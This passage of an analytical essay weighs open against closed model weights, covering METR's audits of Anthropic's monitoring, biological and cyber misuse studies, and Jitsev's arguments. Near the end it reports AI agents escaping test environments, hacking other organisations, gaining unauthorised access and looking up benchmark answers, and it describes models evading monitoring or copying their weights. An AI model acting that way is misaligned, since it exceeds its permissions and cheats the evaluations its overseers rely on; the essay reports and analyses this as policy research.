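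The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. Even among those tested, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 0.7, and their scores varied only weakly with the numbers in the puzzles. Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that their puzzles are not diverse enough. The scores are therefore weak evidence about AI in late 2026, but the method can still expose a weakness that a standard benchmark misses.

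The study only weakly supports the case for openness, because its tests needed little of it. Nezhurina and colleagues questioned the closed models through programming interfaces, as any customer could, and found serious failures. They published their code and the models' raw answers, so others can check the work without access to the models' weights.

Openness mattered more when they tried to explain a success. They had published the original puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved nearly every version of it but did badly on a similar puzzle they had not yet published. They suspected that the original had leaked into Claude's training data, so the model had learned this puzzle rather than how to solve similar ones. A leak is less certain because only a month had passed, and they couldn't search Anthropic's data to check.

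However, they could retrain a model with public weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored close to zero on the puzzle. After training on examples of it, the model scored close to 1 on most versions but still did poorly on the unpublished one, much like Claude. A leak could therefore have produced Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't show that a leak occurred.

Nezhurina and colleagues also could not rule out that the puzzles were in the training data of o1-preview and o3-mini, so even those models' good scores are hard to interpret. A tester who can only query a model can show that it fails, but can't be sure why it succeeds without knowing what it was trained on. This matters for safety whenever a developer offers a good test result as evidence that a model is reliable.

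### Private audits

The best recent evidence about frontier models comes from private access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The three reviewers, who work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. They concluded from those examples that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

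They still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anyone who read only the public version would have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

This supports Jitsev's complaint that outsiders cannot properly check a closed developer's claims. It is also evidence for structured access, because METR found the weakness without anyone releasing the weights. However, the review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's report, so it was a check of the company's account, not a test of the models.

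Later auditors got more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined the danger of AI systems taking over AI research and drew on extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had also publicly disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject (METR, 2026).

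Private auditors can therefore find faults and report them publicly, but unlike Thiel, they depend on the developer's permission. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, but a less cooperative company could have stopped publication. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology without changing any conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any.

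LAION had no such control over Thiel's report. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or even months. LAION said earlier notice would have let it remove the links sooner. That is a fair complaint about how the researchers disclosed the findings, and they could have notified LAION without giving it a veto.

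Open data also allowed LAION to check Thiel's result against the fingerprint lists and dispute his estimate of the total. Readers of METR's reviews can't check the examples Anthropic withheld, so they have to trust METR's judgement of them.

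## The case for keeping weights closed, and the replies

Few people who want to restrict weights want every model closed. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that open release had so far done more good than harm. They proposed withholding only some highly capable models, which they expected to appear soon, and perhaps only until society was better prepared. They feared harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

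The record contains no direct answer from Jitsev on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A petition and a project proposal he co-wrote and three letters he signed relate to these dangers indirectly. Other people have given more detailed replies.

### Nobody can undo a release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A company that learns its closed model has helped someone plan an attack can ban the user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of these things, and anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

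Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which well-meaning people accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to their own needs, and standard tests often missed the change. We may therefore learn little from a developer's safety tests about the versions other people make.

Open models can also help people attack closed ones. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used two open models to develop an attack on safeguards, then found that it also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Licences offer little protection, because they will not deter someone planning a serious crime. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

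Advocates of openness accept that release is irreversible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, treat irreversibility as one of the properties that make open models useful as well as risky, because a developer cannot take a model away from people who rely on it. They disagree with supporters of restriction mainly about how much harm follows.

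### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

Seger and colleagues expect highly capable models to favour attackers over defenders, partly because fixes are hard to distribute. Someone with the weights can also search for weaknesses and add harmful abilities without being monitored.

In October 2023, Jitsev signed Mozilla's Joint Statement, which replies to arguments of this kind. It concedes that malicious people can abuse open models, but says they can abuse proprietary technology too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It calls the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Seger and colleagues don't hold that view, since they also want outside audits and democratic oversight. The statement also doesn't mention that a closed provider can cut off an abuser, which is the difference that matters most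 to them.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reply. It quotes the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which says security experts generally think that publishing security tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers, who will often get the tools anyway. This is plausible for hacking, because a bank can use the same model as its attackers to find the holes in its own systems. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because defenders need vaccines and hospitals, which a downloaded model does not supply.

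Kapoor and colleagues ask for a comparison before anyone draws a conclusion. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), their summary of the paper, sets out six steps:

1. Name the threat and the people who pose it.
2. Estimate how large the risk is without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Estimate the marginal risk, compared with both closed models and older technology such as web search.
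5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They give the example of a 2023 MIT study that examined what open language models could tell someone about making pandemic viruses and recommended avoiding the spread of weights. The study didn't check what the same person could find on the internet. When RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, people with language models did not do significantly better than people with only the internet.

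The framework doesn't always support openness. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, but considerable for fake intimate images, for which they saw no easy defence. The school cases that Thiel linked to Stable Diffusion 1.5 fit that judgement. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that a low marginal risk can rise as models improve, so their finding on software flaws needs checking against newer models.

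### Biological weapons

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, considers the worst kind of misuse, amateurs making biological weapons. It estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help them do this would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of this comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people.

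The author puts the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. But a 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths averages only 30,000 deaths a year, so an average of 100,000 requires either a chance of about 0.33% or a pandemic worse than COVID-19. The estimate also depends on the number of moderately competent bioterrorists, which the author admits is very uncertain.

The estimate assumes that the models help amateurs. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

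Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). People in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. However, the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A huge effect is therefore unlikely, but AI could still have doubled the chance of success.

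None of these models had open weights, but the developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off. The participants therefore used something closer to an open model without safeguards than to the public versions. This makes the trial relevant to open weights, at least for models of that generation, but it didn't test retraining a model on specialist data, which open weights allow, or what a trained biologist could do with a model. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so the best of them are now probably more capable than any model in the trial.

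### Cyberattacks, and safety through training data

In *SafeLMM* (Nguyen, Kaczmarczyk et al.), Jitsev and 23 co-authors proposed making open models safer before release. They planned to train models of up to 34 billion weights on carefully filtered text and images, and to publish the data, models and tools. Removing a model's safeguards does not give it abilities it never learned, so this approach suits open weights better than teaching a model to refuse.

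But the proposal defines safety in terms of other dangers: copyright, bias, toxic content, privacy, hate speech and illegal material. It comes closest to addressing serious misuse with a plan to filter out pictures of government identity documents and train the models to refuse help with crimes. Filtering can also distort what a model learns. In one worked example, the method turns a passage about people kidnapping Catholic orphans into one about rescuing Buddhist orphans.

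Moonshot has since tried the same general approach on hacking. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
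| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the attack material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, which had come out only three months earlier. The removal evidently left most of the ability intact, perhaps because a model that gets better at programming also gets better at breaking programs.

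A more thorough attempt might do better. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so the base may already have learned from hacking material. But Moonshot's test doesn't show how much of the lost ability someone could restore by retraining the published weights. The essay on biological weapons offers a guess that filtering out virology data might cut that risk by a factor of two or three.

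Moonshot said it made the cuts to avoid extending what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, since the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one doesn't. But this also shows a weakness in judging each release by the risk it adds. If developers compare a new model with the open models already available, every release can look almost harmless while the total risk keeps rising. Kapoor and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing open models with closed ones and older technology.

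*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 failed all 41 tasks that required taking control of part of the Chrome browser, while the most capable models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average. That suggests a low marginal risk, but the institutes tested the closed American models with their safeguards off, and the public versions have them on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so an attacker may well prefer it to a stronger model that refuses.

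### Rules for uses

Another reply is that regulation should target what people do with AI. LAION's letter of September 2023, which Jitsev signed, asks the EU to concentrate on applications and leave the underlying technology alone. This works well when an identifiable person or organization is responsible for the application. A regulator can inspect a hospital's diagnostic system, and forbid the hospital from using that system, whether the model inside it is open or closed.

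Regulating applications of AI works badly against misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack won't seek a regulator's approval, and the law can usually punish the attack only afterwards. Seger and colleagues therefore want governments to oversee the release of the most dangerous models, with licensing as one option.

The letter Jitsev had signed in April was less categorical. In it, LAION accepted regulating foundation models in proportion to their risk but objected to treating them all as high-risk. It also asked that the systems identified by "broad scientific consensus" as highest-risk be tested in an isolated environment with strong security. That position is compatible with closing some models, but the letter doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails the test.

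### Loss of control

Seger and colleagues mention models that might evade monitoring, acquire money and computing power, or copy their own weights to other machines. They call these abilities more speculative than the others they discuss. If such a model were open, thousands of people could run it without monitoring, and its developer could not shut the copies down.

The essay on biological weapons puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30% and treats this as a much larger danger than bioterrorism. Open weights might reduce the takeover risk, because they let researchers outside the companies retrain models and study their internal activity, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author therefore thinks that releasing models that can help amateurs make biological weapons is probably worth the expected deaths, but won't campaign for it because the expected harm is large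 and the benefit uncertain.

This is close to Jitsev's case for independent research, with a downside he has never discussed. But the author expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up AI research by about half, or survive and copy themselves without human help. The benefit would also be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

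A commenter on the essay objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which a developer could publish without releasing its best model. The author replied that researchers did use models of 70 billion weights and would move to larger ones. Jitsev's own work partly supports the commenter, since the retraining experiment with the family puzzles used a Llama model of 8 billion weights. But safety research on small models would miss the abilities that Jitsev says appear only at large scale.

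In 2026 closed developers had trouble containing their own systems. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The EU's AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

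These escapes show that keeping weights secret does not contain an AI agent. The AI Office's dissatisfaction also supports Jitsev's complaint that outsiders learn too little from closed developers. But the incidents do not show that open models are safer. Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. A company whose agent escapes can at least stop running it and change the model before anyone else gets a copy.

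Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. This is a reason for caution about today's open models, though the cause could be weaker safety work by their developers rather than the release of the weights.

### The petition's secured laboratories

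Jitsev comes closest to answering the concern about catastrophic risk in a petition he co-wrote with Schuhmann and others in March 2023. They call slowing AI research to make it safer "understandable but untenable". They argue that companies and states would carry on "in the dark", while public researchers would lose the ability to examine advanced systems.

This is a reasonable objection to a voluntary pause. It has less force against a pause that governments could enforce on companies, and almost none against keeping weights closed, because a public laboratory could continue its research at full speed without publishing every model it trained.

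Schuhmann and colleagues also accept that some research is too dangerous to do in the open. Their international facility would include safety laboratories with "well-defined security levels, akin to those used in biological research labs". Internationally renowned experts would do high-risk work there under rules made by democratic institutions, and would design countermeasures to developments likely to cause serious harm. Laboratories with security levels have to restrict who can enter and what can leave, so Jitsev and his co-authors do not want everyone to have access to everything.

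They don't say whether those things would include weights. The petition asks for the facility's models to be open source and for the results of safety research to be available to society at large, but makes no explicit exception for models that turn out to be dangerous. The comparison with biology suggests such an exception. A high-security laboratory publishes papers about a deadly virus without sending samples to everyone who asks, and the equivalent would be to publish the findings about a dangerous model but withhold its weights. Nothing in the record shows that Jitsev would draw that conclusion, however.

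### Access without release

Seger and colleagues propose structured access for much the same purpose as the petition's laboratories. The main difference is that the petition would have a public institution own the model and scientists run the facility, while structured access usually leaves a company holding the weights and often choosing its examiners. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that examiners can still criticize a company under this arrangement, though on terms the company sets.

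Seger and colleagues say only that such alternatives capture "some of the same" benefits as open release. A researcher with temporary access can test a model but can't build on it freely or keep it if the company withdraws access. Weights shared with researchers can also leak. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers case by case, and somebody leaked them within a week or so. Letting researchers work on the developer's own machines lowers that risk but makes them more dependent on the developer.

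Özcan and colleagues would make the degree of openness depend on each model's risk, with developers publishing weights only after credible evidence that they could control the dangers. But there is no common standard for deciding this, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models. American restrictions would not remove the leading Chinese models from the internet.

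Restriction may therefore mostly provide a delay. Seger and colleagues themselves recommend staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access. They cite estimates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from at least $4.6 million in 2020 to about $450,000 in 2022. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model has reached the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Half a year is useful against hacking if software companies use the closed models to find and fix flaws in their software during that time, but it is far too short to prepare hospitals for a new pandemic.
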